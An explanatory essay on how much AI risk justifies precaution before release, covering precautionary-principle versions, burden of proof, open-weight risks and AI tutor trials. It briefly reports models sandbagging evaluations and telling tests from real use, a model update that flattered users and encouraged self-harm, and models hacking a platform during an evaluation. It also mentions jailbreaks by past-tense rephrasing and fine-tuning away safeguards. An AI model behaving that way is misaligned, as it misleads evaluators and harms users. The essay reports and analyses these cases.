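# How much AI risk justifies precaution before release: public views, expert views and workable standards

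## What precaution before release means

Precaution before release means holding back an AI system, or limiting who may use it and how, because it might cause serious harm that nobody has yet proved or ruled out. Regulators have long applied the same idea to medicines, pesticides and food additives. Its general form is the precautionary principle, a family of rules that permit or require action against serious possible harm before the science is settled. These rules differ enough that two people who favour precaution for AI can want opposite decisions about the same system.

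Suppose a developer is testing a newly trained model, and the model answers questions about growing a dangerous virus. Some of the biologists who read the answers think a novice could follow them, while others think a novice would fail in the lab, and nobody has run the experiment. The model is also very good at ordinary office work, and customers are waiting for it. The developer cannot show whether releasing it would lead to an outbreak.

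The developer could stop at several points. Development covers training and testing. Internal use is the developer's own use of the model, for research or other work, whether or not the model is ever released. Release, also called deployment, means making the model available to people outside the company, and it comes in degrees. The developer might admit a few outside testers, or sell access through its own servers, where it can watch for misuse and switch the model off. Or it might publish the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, for anyone to download, after which no one can recall the copies. A rule that applies only at release does not cover the earlier stages. It would keep the virus answers from the public, but an employee, or a thief who got into the company's computers, could still read them.

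### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

In ordinary speech, a risk is any chance of harm. Decision theorists use the word more strictly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* defines decisions under risk as those in which people know the possible outcomes and can give each one a probability, as an insurer can with house fires. Under uncertainty, they know the possible outcomes but have no probabilities for them, or only vague and partial ones. Under ignorance, they don't know all the possible outcomes.

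The virus question mostly involves uncertainty, because we know the bad outcome but have no defensible estimate of its probability. It also involves some ignorance, since people will use a widely available model in ways that no tester thought of. The OECD's *The PP and innovation* imagines a regulator who must decide whether to approve the first steam engine. Nobody in the early 1800s could have foreseen the consequences, which included mass prosperity, modern warfare and a warming climate, let alone estimated their probabilities.

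A decision maker who knows the odds can multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and compare the totals. Without the odds, that method fails, and the methods that replace it can lead to different choices. The encyclopedia gives an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. A lake seems to be dying, and its managers can add iron acetate or do nothing. Some scientists think the treatment will save the lake, some think the lake will recover anyway, and others think it will die whatever anyone does. If the death of the lake is scored at −12 and the treatment's harm to the land animals that drink there at −5, the worst result of treating is −17 and the worst result of doing nothing is −12. Under the maximin rule, which picks the option with the least bad worst case, the managers would do nothing.

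Another rule, minimax regret, is to choose the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best available option is smallest. Treating falls short by at most 5, while doing nothing could fall short by 7 if the lake dies when treatment would have saved it, so this rule favours treating. Hansson regards maximin as the precautionary rule, while Chisholm and Clarke defend minimax regret because it gives some weight to benefits forgone. People who agree on every value and every scientific possibility can therefore still disagree about which choice is the cautious one.

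### From clean air to a general principle

The precautionary principle began in Germany as the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, from a word for making provision in advance. Aronson's *When I use a word . . . . The Precautionary Principle* traces it to German clean-air legislation of the 1960s and 1970s. The federal government declared it a guiding principle of environmental policy in 1976 and again in 1986. The Umweltbundesamt, Germany's environment agency, distinguishes it in *Precautionary principle* (2021) from the duty to prevent danger, which applies once damage is foreseeable with reasonable probability. Precaution allows the state to act earlier, on plausible or serious indications of a risk, and whoever is causing the risk may then have to refute those indications.

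The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) dates the principle's first international recognition to 1982, when the United Nations General Assembly adopted the World Charter for Nature. Under the charter, an activity should not go ahead if people do not fully understand its possible harmful effects. Governments agreed to a weaker version in Rio de Janeiro ten years later. Under Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), when there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is not "a reason for postponing cost-effective measures".

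*The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, by the philosophers Turner and Hartzell (2004), discusses how little this wording demands. Someone who takes no precautions still complies, provided they do not cite scientific uncertainty as the reason. The same wording would let an AI developer release a model without safeguards if its reason was that a competitor was about to launch.

In January 1998, the Science and Environmental Health Network helped bring 32 scientists, lawyers, treaty negotiators and activists to a conference at Wingspread, the Johnson Foundation's headquarters. The participants complained that policy at the time gave new products the benefit of the doubt and left victims to prove the damage. Under their statement in the network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), "precautionary measures should be taken" against any threat of harm to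 health or the environment, even where some causes and effects remain unproved.

They added that the proponent of an activity should bear the burden of proof. Whoever bears this burden must supply the evidence and loses if it is inconclusive, which is the developer's situation. Turner and Hartzell point out that this demand is separate from the demand for precautions, since someone could accept that precautions are necessary without deciding who must take them and who must pay.

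The European Commission's communication of February 2000 falls somewhere between these texts. It covered health and the environment, and came long before the Commission drafted any law on AI. The Commission wanted officials first to identify a possible harmful effect and then to obtain as complete a scientific evaluation as they could. Precaution becomes relevant if the risk is still too uncertain to determine. A minority scientific opinion can count, provided its holders are credible. Doing nothing can be a legitimate response, as can a research programme, a public warning or a total ban. Measures should not aim at zero risk, and officials should revisit them as the science develops. Makers of drugs, pesticides and food additives already had to supply evidence of safety before sale. The Commission accepted that authorities might place the same burden of proof on other producers in particular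 cases, but refused to make it a general rule.

The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* compared treaties and European laws and found that they differ in how much evidence they require and how strongly they oblige public bodies to act. Under European food law, for example, authorities "may" adopt provisional measures once an assessment has identified a possible harm to health, while the directive on genetically modified organisms requires member states to ensure that all appropriate measures are taken. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2015) reported that most experts agree the precautionary principle does not in itself call for bans or a reversed burden of proof. Anyone who invokes the principle for AI therefore has to say which version they mean.

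### The three parts of a precautionary rule

According to Turner and Hartzell, the philosopher Neil Manson found in 2002 that all these wordings share three parts. The harm condition, which Manson calls the "damage condition", specifies the kind of harm that matters. The knowledge condition specifies how much we must know about the link between the activity and that harm. The remedy specifies the precaution to take. Together they form a rule: if the possible harm is bad enough and the evidence for it is good enough, take this precaution.

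The philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, calls the three parts a tripod and treats each as adjustable. Specifying all three gives one "version" of the principle. In one of his two examples, the mere possibility of irreversible harm is enough to ban an activity. The other requires some scientific evidence that the activity will lead to irreversible harm, and the remedy is to substitute an alternative if that is feasible. Both concern the same harm, but a company that could operate under the second rule could go out of business under the first.

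Lowering the harm condition brings more activities under the rule. A version that concerns only mass deaths would cover the virus answers but not, say, a model that gives poor financial advice, while the Wingspread wording could cover any threat to health. The harm condition is often loosely worded. Reviewing Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Manson complained that Steel leaves "catastrophic" and "irreversible" largely unexplained. Steel seems to count damage as irreversible when recovery takes a long time, and Manson asked how long is too long. An AI standard would have the same problem if it borrowed these words instead of using something countable, such as deaths or money lost.

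The knowledge condition can require anything from bare possibility to near proof. At the low end is what Manson calls the catastrophe principle, under which the mere possibility of a catastrophe is enough to require precaution. Manson objects that precautions might themselves end in catastrophe, which leads easily to the common complaint that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid everything. At the high end, Turner and Hartzell observe that a rule demanding too much evidence no longer applies where the science is uncertain, which is where it was meant to apply. Steel's version, as Manson reads it, can also apply where the probabilities are known, so a measured one-in-a-thousand chance of an epidemic could call for precaution.

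One of Manson's sample knowledge conditions is met when nobody has proved beyond reasonable doubt that the technology does *not* cause the harm. Most knowledge conditions require some evidence of danger, but this one requires only a lack of proof of safety. A drafter who words the condition this way shifts the burden of proof to the developer, even if the text doesn't say so explicitly.

Remedies vary at least as much. Turner and Hartzell distinguish abstinence, prevention, mitigation and amelioration. In the virus case, abstinence would mean not releasing the model. Prevention would mean training it to refuse such questions, which makes the harm less likely. Mitigation reduces the damage without stopping the activity, for instance by keeping the model on company servers so that staff can cut off access at the first sign of misuse. Amelioration repairs damage afterwards, for instance through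 a compensation fund that the developer could set up in advance. The OECD would add small pilots and periodic reviews, which let a regulator learn from limited use before allowing more. A rule may also either permit its remedy or require it, and Steel notes that the philosopher Per Sandin counts this as a fourth part of the rule.

### One model, two rules

A weak version of precaution amounts to "uncertainty is no excuse for inaction", and a strong one to "no release until safety is shown". The table applies one of each to the virus case, with the same harm condition in both so that the other differences are easier to see.

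| | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Harm condition | The model could help someone cause an outbreak with mass deaths | The same |
| Knowledge condition | Some scientific evidence points to this harm | Nobody has shown that the model is safe in this respect |
| Remedy | Add affordable safeguards now, without waiting for proof: block the virus answers, watch for misuse, pay for a trial with novices | Do not release the model until the developer has shown that it is safe |
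| Who loses if the evidence stays inconclusive | Those who want to stop the release | The developer |
| Decision | The developer may release the model with safeguards | The developer must hold it back |

Both rules apply to this model, because the judgement of some of the biologists is at least some evidence of harm and nobody has shown that the model is safe. The weak rule requires the developer to provide safeguards for the public but lets it decide whether to release the model. With customers waiting, it will probably release it. The strong rule forbids release, however much customers would pay. Supporters of the two rules can therefore disagree about release even if they agree on the facts and on how likely an outbreak is.

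In this case, the two rules lead to different outcomes because their remedies differ. A rule that combined the weak rule's test of evidence with the strong rule's remedy would still require the developer to hold the model back, because the biologists' worries pass that test. A rule that combined the strong rule's test with the weak rule's remedy would let the release go ahead with safeguards. Arguing about how worried the biologists are would therefore not resolve the disagreement.

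The knowledge condition matters more when the evidence is weaker. Suppose every biologist had expected the novice to fail, but still nobody had run the experiment. The weak rule would require nothing, not even a filter on the virus answers. The strong rule would still block release, because an untested opinion that the model is harmless may not be enough to show that it is.

Suppose, finally, that the developer pays for the trial and the novices fail. The developer then has a good case for relaxing the filters under the weak rule, but under the strong rule it has to persuade someone that one trial, with one virus and a few dozen volunteers, is enough to show safety. The strong rule as written doesn't specify how much evidence would be enough.

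## Why general-purpose AI is hard to judge in advance

Drug regulators also have to decide how much evidence of safety is enough, and they have decades of practice. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires a company to test a drug before selling it, then uses the results to decide whether to allow the sale. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) call this approval regulation and ask how well it would fit the most advanced AI models.

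Testing before release works well for drugs. The company names the disease it wants to treat, checks for basic toxicity in people who don't have the disease, and then measures safety and benefit in patients who do. The molecule stays the same throughout, so researchers can combine results from thousands of patients. They also know where to look for most of the harms. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and toxicologists have standard ways to measure liver damage and estimate its probability. Clinical trials can take up to a decade in total, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving frontier AI models.

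### What a trial of a general model would lack

A drug trial tests a treatment for a particular disease, but a general-purpose AI model has no single use to test. Customers might use the same model to draft contracts, teach fractions or advise patients, and nobody can list all the uses beforehand. Testing therefore can't anticipate every failure, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review to which more than 100 experts contributed. In one study it describes, researchers tuned language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their scores on standard tests hardly changed.

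The product also changes after release. A developer can update a hosted model at any time, and customers can connect it to new tools or fine-tune it (train it further on their own data). Carpenter and Ezell point out that such changes can alter the risk, which makes it hard to say when a modified model counts as a new one. Tests of one version also cannot reveal problems that a later update introduces. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Outside evaluators found only after the update's release that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

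A drug trial compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment, and that comparison stays the same throughout the trial. A new AI model is often compared with the models already available, and the risk it adds to that baseline is its marginal risk. But rivals release new models every few months, so the baseline keeps rising. Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of releases can raise the total risk substantially even if each one adds an acceptable amount.

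Long-run effects are even harder to study. A three-year trial could detect whether a model made its users worse at their jobs over that time, but by then most of them would have moved on to other models. Even reviewers of the evidence have trouble keeping up. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they published an early update because the field was moving too fast for a yearly report.

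AI models also increasingly distinguish tests from real use, a problem that drug trials don't have because a molecule acts the same way inside and outside a trial. In some experiments, models have performed worse on evaluations than they could, which researchers call sandbagging.

A regulatory agency might reduce some of this ignorance about AI. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites Amy Kapczynski, an adviser to the project, who has argued that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. But the institute's earlier summary of an expert discussion, *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation?* (2024), calls an FDA for AI "a blunt metaphor" and says there is no consensus on what would count as efficacy.

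Compulsory testing would add more evidence about the harms testers think of than about those they don't. Carpenter and Ezell compare attempts to provoke bad behaviour from a model with the stress tests of financial institutions before the 2008 crisis. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston, described the general problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", Collingridge wrote, and by the time the need is obvious, change has become slow, difficult and expensive. A regulator could easily impose conditions on a new model that nobody depends on yet, but would have little evidence of which conditions it needs. Once hospitals and banks have built software on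 the model, the regulator has the evidence but can't act on it without disrupting them.

The speed of AI makes both sides of the dilemma worse. Early on, regulators have less time to study each model before the next arrives, and major legislation usually takes years. People then quickly come to depend on the technology. They have taken up AI faster than they did the personal computer, and by early 2026 at least 700 million were using the leading systems every week, according to Bengio and colleagues. A small number of models also support applications in healthcare, finance and education, so a fault in one model can spread to all the applications that rely on it. Regulators may have only a very short period when they have good evidence and can still act easily, or they may never have one.

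Bengio and colleagues call the resulting choice an evidence dilemma. Acting early may entrench rules that don't work, while waiting for proof may leave people exposed to harm. How long to wait depends partly on how much anyone would learn by waiting.

*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation* (2025), which applies Collingridge's dilemma to AI, points out that Collingridge did not think the problem was hopeless. He proposed a kind of trial and error in which people build technologies that are easy to change, introduce them in small steps, and limit the harm from mistakes. People can follow this approach without forecasting every harm, provided they can still correct their mistakes. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling draw on his work to argue for more accountable innovation.

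### The cryptography findings of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies reported them to the US government and have not named the algorithms or published their methods.

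OpenAI and Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research poses no immediate threat to the public. The newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers, use different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses. Both companies now plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by the middle of 2027, years earlier than they had intended. Johnson (2026) writes in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that the statement strongly suggests no "cryptography apocalypse" is imminent.

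The discovery was not a complete surprise, since both companies test their models' cryptographic abilities before release. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described two attacks that researchers found with an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a post-quantum digital signature scheme, and the other worked against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither affected any system in use. A list of risks from that summer could therefore have included "might help break ciphers", but not the specific weaknesses that the companies announced in December or which systems would need replacing.

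The companies tested the models before release, so they learned of the weaknesses before any customer could use the models to find them, which gave defenders more time. A rule that applied only at release would not have covered the discovery, which happened inside the companies.

Holding the models back also does not fix the cryptography. The companies note that American labs are not the only ones doing research, and they cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That is a good reason to look for weaknesses early but a weaker reason to release the models, since release could make new attacks available to people who could never have built such a model.

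### Regulating models or their applications

Critics of precaution argue that if nobody can foresee what a general technology will do, governments should not hold it back until someone proves it safe. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, made an early version of this argument in *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The paper describes AI as a general-purpose technology, meaning one that affects most of the economy, and advises governments to wait and craft targeted solutions if specific problems occur. It cites genetically modified crops as a warning, arguing that African countries that delayed approving them lost thousands of lives to malnourishment.

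ITIF was writing more than three years before ChatGPT, and the policies it opposed included bans on delivery robots and a proposed national board to license "major" algorithms. It accepted precaution for nuclear power because a mistake there could be catastrophic. Its objection to precaution for AI therefore depends on the factual claim that most innovations pose modest and reversible risks. Someone who accepted ITIF's reasoning could still want precaution for a model that might help start an epidemic.

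*The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, presents drug approval as a typical use of precaution. It argues that risk-management frameworks of this kind are poorly suited to generative models such as ChatGPT, and recommends regulating specific applications case by case.

Howell's follow-up for the same institute, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* (2024), argues that no risk-management process can prevent harms that are unknowable in advance. Howell considers some harm inevitable while society learns, and prefers rules for particular uses, with insurance to deal with the consequences. Wang and Barocas (2025) agree in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* that generative AI is a poor target for regulation because it is so general and adaptable.

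Assessing a single application provides much of what a trial of the whole model lacks. A regulator of medical chatbots can identify the patients and which wrong answers would hurt them, and can compare the chatbot with a nurse on a telephone line. General tests are a poor substitute for this kind of assessment. Bengio and colleagues cite a medical study, covering more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models that did well on benchmarks still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers.

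But some harms come from the model itself, whatever its application. In July 2026, OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). According to METR, an independent evaluator, the models were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. They were not running in a customer's application, so a rule for medical chatbots or tutoring software would not have prevented the harm.

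A regulator of tutoring software has no reason to check whether it can break ciphers, yet the model underneath may be able to. Every school, bank and hospital could in principle run its own checks, but Carpenter and Ezell observe that companies that deploy a model may lack the developer's expertise, money and inside information. It is more efficient to test the model once, before it reaches them.

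Insurance can compensate a patient for bad advice, but it can't undo deaths in an epidemic, and the claims might bankrupt the insurer. The critics make a strong case that rules for each use should handle the harms specific to it, but their argument doesn't justify releasing a model without testing it for dangers it would carry into every use.

### What developers can still assess

Developers can test a model for a dangerous ability without listing its uses. The trial with novices in the virus case would measure whether the model helps people grow a virus, regardless of why customers wanted the model. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes one decision based on ability. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold in cybersecurity and that it would at first limit the model's strongest cybersecurity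 capabilities to trusted testers.

Such tests are better at finding an ability than at ruling one out. If the novices succeed, the danger is real, but if they fail, more skilled users might still have succeeded, or the model might have underperformed in the test. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

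Developers can also hire people to attack a model's safeguards before release. The results are useful but become outdated as attackers find new methods. Bengio and colleagues mention research in which rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense was enough to get around a model's safety training.

Safeguards offer less protection once a developer has published a model's weights. According to Casper and colleagues, users can easily switch off separate filters, and with enough fine-tuning they can undo any model's safeguards. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data may give longer-lasting protection. Researchers have significantly reduced models' knowledge of biological threats this way, although one team found a version of the method ineffective on OpenAI's gpt-oss.

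It is much easier to judge in advance whether a release can be reversed, because that depends mostly on how the developer releases the model. OpenAI could withdraw the faulty GPT-4o update because the model ran on its own servers. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after researchers at Amazon found a way round Fable's safety rules. Anthropic could not tell quickly enough which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from all customers, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls*. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July.

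Even when a release can be reversed, reversing it can do harm. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that episodes like this can disrupt businesses worldwide, and that nobody knew what would make such a model safe enough to release. After a model is switched off, its users also still have whatever they learned from it.

Nobody can switch off published weights in this way, because anyone who downloads them has a complete copy that runs on their own computer. Casper and colleagues give the example of gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. Taking a model down from a website makes it harder to find, but people can still use and share the copies they have. Theft of weights would be just as hard to undo, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025.

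Once a model's weights are public, its developer can offer a safer version but can't make anyone install it. For this reason, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that open models need a different margin of safety. But open weights also let independent researchers study a model, and let people adapt it to minority languages or keep sensitive data on their own machines. If the model isn't capable enough to be dangerous, these benefits may easily outweigh the risk of publishing it.

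A developer that is unsure can offer the model through its own servers first and publish the weights later, which is close to what Collingridge recommended. The first stage may reveal unexpected uses while the developer can still change its plans. But it won't show what people could do with the model after removing its safeguards, so before publication, testers need to remove the safeguards themselves and measure what the model can do.

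## Whether developers should have to prove benefit first

Some doubt about a model will remain however well its developer tests it, so whoever sets the rules for release has to decide who must reduce that doubt, and how far. The table lists four standards of proof, from lax to strict, and shows how each applies to the model that might help a novice grow a virus, before anyone has run the trial.

| Standard | Who must show what | Result for the untested model |
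|---|---|---|
| Proof of harm | Opponents must show that serious harm is likely | The developer may release it, because nobody can show that an outbreak is likely |
| Proof of tolerable risk | The developer must show that the remaining risk is below an agreed limit | The developer must first run the trial, or add safeguards strong enough to meet the limit |
| Proof of safety | The developer must show that the model will not cause the harm | The developer must hold it back, perhaps even after a reassuring trial |
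| Certainty of benefit | The developer must show that the model's effects are certain to be good | The developer must hold it back, even if every biologist thinks it harmless |

### Who holds each standard

In *The Proactionary Principle*, the philosopher Max More argues that because people's freedom to innovate is valuable, those who propose restrictions should have to prove harm. They should consider a restriction only if the possible impact has both "significant probability and severity". Even then he prefers compensation and repair to prohibition, though he would give irreversible effects priority over temporary ones. He drafted the text as a replacement for the precautionary principle after a 2004 summit of the Extropy Institute, which promotes technological progress. A revised version, *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), adds that decision makers should hear from everyone affected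 and arrange in advance to revisit each decision.

Most regulators of dangerous products require some form of proof that the risk is tolerable. Drug agencies approve medicines with known side effects if the benefits are large enough, and the European Commission's 2000 communication rejected zero risk as an aim. AI companies that limit a model once it reaches a dangerous level of ability are also setting a limit on tolerable risk, even if they don't state it as a number.

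The Wingspread participants wanted something closer to proof of safety. So do the supporters of the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, launched in October 2025. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The signatories want to prohibit its development until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until it has "strong public buy-in". They include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the institute has counted more than 71,000 signatures.

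The statement is narrower than a general rule for AI, since many signatories want developers to keep building tools for medicine and science. But it applies to development, so a company could not build a superintelligence even for internal use. Because the statement also requires public buy-in, the prohibition would stay if scientists agreed that a superintelligence would be safe but the public still didn't want one.

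Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, says the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. His reading is milder than the statement's wording, because safety measures can be adequate while some risk remains. White House officials rejected the concern behind the statement. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reported that Michael Kratsios, the president's science policy director, had recently dismissed the existential risk from AI.

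Organisations that demand certainty of benefit for AI in general are hard to find. Drug law comes closest because it requires a company to show that its medicine works, but it accepts good trials as sufficient evidence. Individual institutions sometimes ask for evidence of benefit too. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that the University of Maryland built an AI assistant for its 40,000 students, and that the provost asked a researcher to study it before the university offered it to all of them.

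### The case for strict proof

Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, complains that nobody developing these systems has been "asking humanity if this is OK". People invited to join a drug trial can refuse, and those who join sign a consent form. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes an eight-week trial of an AI tutor in Sierra Leone for which researchers obtained consent from parents and teachers and assent from students, and a national ethics committee reviewed the plan. Developers seek nothing similar from bystanders before releasing a far more capable model, although an outbreak started with its help would kill people who had never used it or heard of its developer, and who had no share in the profits.

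Individual consent can't be the test, though. If everyone at risk had a veto, one person could stop any technology. The people a withheld model would have helped didn't agree to wait, either. The consent argument therefore works better as a case for a collective decision, which is roughly what the signatories mean by public buy-in. They don't specify which public would have to agree or how to measure its agreement. A public could also knowingly accept a risky model, so consent doesn't require certainty. The argument does support a stricter standard for harm to outsiders than for harm to customers, who can at least decide whether to risk a badly drafted contract.

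Developers also hold most of the evidence. They have the model, the test results and the records of how people use it, while outsiders see only what the company publishes. If opponents carry the burden of proof, the developer of the virus model has a good reason not to pay for the trial with novices, because without it nobody can prove harm and the company can sell. Moving the burden to the developer reverses that incentive. It also makes sense for the party that will profit from release to pay for the tests.

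Finally, some harms cannot be undone. A developer that holds back a harmless model for six months can release it later and still get most of the benefit. If it publishes the weights of a dangerous model, it cannot recall the copies or reverse any deaths that result. This is a strong reason for caution when the risk is an epidemic, but a weak one for AI in general, since many mistakes are easy to correct. Delay can also cause irreversible harm, for instance when a patient dies before a treatment arrives.

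### The case for accepting uncertainty

No technology has ever met a standard of certainty. More argues that if earlier societies had applied the precautionary principle widely, we would have no chlorinated water, electricity or X-rays. Their inventors could not have proved these technologies beneficial or harmless. Early X-ray workers did suffer burns and cancers, and people learned to use shielding partly because of those injuries.

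More's examples all turned out well, but other technologies reached the market without proof of safety and did great damage. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), a critic of strong precaution, points to a collection of case studies in which governments reacted too slowly, including to asbestos and to DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors once gave to pregnant women. This history is a good reason not to require certainty before release, but it doesn't justify releasing everything until someone proves harm.

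More also values what he calls "learning by acting". Much of the evidence about a product appears only when ordinary people use it. For example, a developer can check in advance whether a tutoring program gives correct explanations, but that check won't show whether bored twelve-year-olds will read them.

### Four trials of AI tutors

The makers of AI tutors are probably better placed than other developers to prove benefit before release, because a tutor's purpose is narrow, schools already have tests that measure success, and researchers can randomly assign the tutor to some classes and compare them with the rest. Four randomised trials published in 2026 did this, and their results differ. All four report effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely students' scores are spread. A gain of 0.26 standard deviations moves a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile.

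The Sierra Leone trial covered 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classrooms. Google and its partner Fab AI assigned half the classrooms in each school and grade to use a guided-learning feature of Gemini, Google's AI model, in half their lessons for eight weeks. Pairs of students shared a device, and the teacher planned and led each lesson. An outside firm wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which students had used Gemini. The classes with Gemini gained 0.258 standard deviations more than the others, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.027 to 0.488, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate.

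Students who started ahead gained more, with the effect growing by 0.195 for each standard deviation. If that relationship is linear, a student who started about 1.3 standard deviations below average would have gained nothing. So even this favourable trial doesn't show a benefit for every child.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Randomly chosen grades used Khan Academy, a website for practising mathematics, with its AI tutor Khanmigo in daily sessions for students who were behind. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, or an estimated 0.14 for a student who took part for a full year. But the trial cannot isolate the tutor's effect, because students received the website and tutor together. Khan Academy produces similar gains without the tutor, and the students seldom used it. In the second year,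 the median student sent the tutor no messages on two-thirds of practice days.

Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, wrote in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy* that 0.14 was the number he wanted "to anchor on". The figure is genuine, and Khan noted that his organisation had not designed or run the trial. But if a rule required proof of benefit, someone other than the developer would have to choose in advance which number would count as proof.

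The Maryland trial found that an AI tutor harmed students' performance. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in the autumn of 2025. Half the instructors were randomly assigned to add the university's assistant to their courses. In comparisons between sections of the same course, access lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. The estimated drop across all courses was 0.29 standard deviations, but was less statistically certain. Students with access also took part much less in online coursework, and the estimated drop in grades was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their family to attend college.

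Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, doubts that the assistant caused this. Only about 15% of the students who had access ever used it, and about 40% of those had a single session. The assistant gave answers by default, and only two instructors ended the term with it in tutoring mode, which guides students towards an answer. If it had harmed only its users, they would have had to lose about 1.9 standard deviations on average to produce the overall drop of 0.29, enough to take a middling student almost to the bottom of the class. Some other difference between the two groups of courses may explain much of the result.

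In November 2026 a larger trial, with 7,200 students, contradicted the Maryland result. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) let instructors design their own AI tools, from practice tutors to role-playing exercises. They compared classes that started using the tools immediately with classes that waited a term, and adjusted for each class's results in earlier years. Scores in exams without AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations (interval 0.06 to 0.59). Li and colleagues attribute the gain to the instructors' knowledge of their own students, but the trial was too small to show which tools worked.

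These results suggest that a tutor's effect depends heavily on how teachers set it up and whether students use it, so a developer can't prove its benefit once and for all before release. Halving the width of the Sierra Leone interval would take roughly four times as many classrooms, and the result would still apply only to teacher-led lessons in one district. The product would also keep changing, as it did when Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro for the last three weeks of the trial. Certainty about tutoring alone, which is only one use of a general model, would require new trials for each subject, age group and teaching method, repeated after every major update, with a follow-up long enough to show whether the gains last.

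Release alone would not have settled the question either. Barshay describes a study of 6,000 middle schoolers in Arizona, where students who regularly used an AI mathematics tutor scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar students who didn't. But the regular users may have scored higher because they were more motivated. Learning from release works much better if someone keeps a comparison group.

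A university that had to be certain of benefit could not offer any of these tutors, and one that waited for proof of harm could spend years arguing about the Maryland trial. A university that only had to keep the risk tolerable could offer a tutor in a few randomly chosen courses, watch the grades and withdraw the tutor if they fell. The worst likely outcome is a term of poor marks for some students, a real but limited harm.

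### Sunstein's objection

Requiring proof of safety raises a further problem, even if nobody asks for certainty. Sunstein objects that the strong form of the precautionary principle gives no direction because it forbids "inaction, stringent regulation, and everything in between".

Suppose a model could help scientists design vaccines but also help novices grow viruses. The strong principle rules out releasing it, because nobody has shown that release won't lead to an outbreak. It also rules out holding the model back, because nobody has shown that a vaccine won't then come too late for a natural epidemic. Admitting only approved scientists fails too, because one of them might misuse the model, and someone the developer turned away might have found the vaccine. The principle therefore leaves the developer with no permitted option.

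Sunstein thinks people believe the principle guides them because they look at only some of the risks. We dislike losses more than we like equal gains, so deaths caused by a new model weigh more with us than deaths it could have prevented. We also tend to think of nature as harmless and to worry about whatever comes easily to mind. Air crashes, for example, get far more public attention than heat waves. He calls overlooking the side effects of regulation "system neglect".

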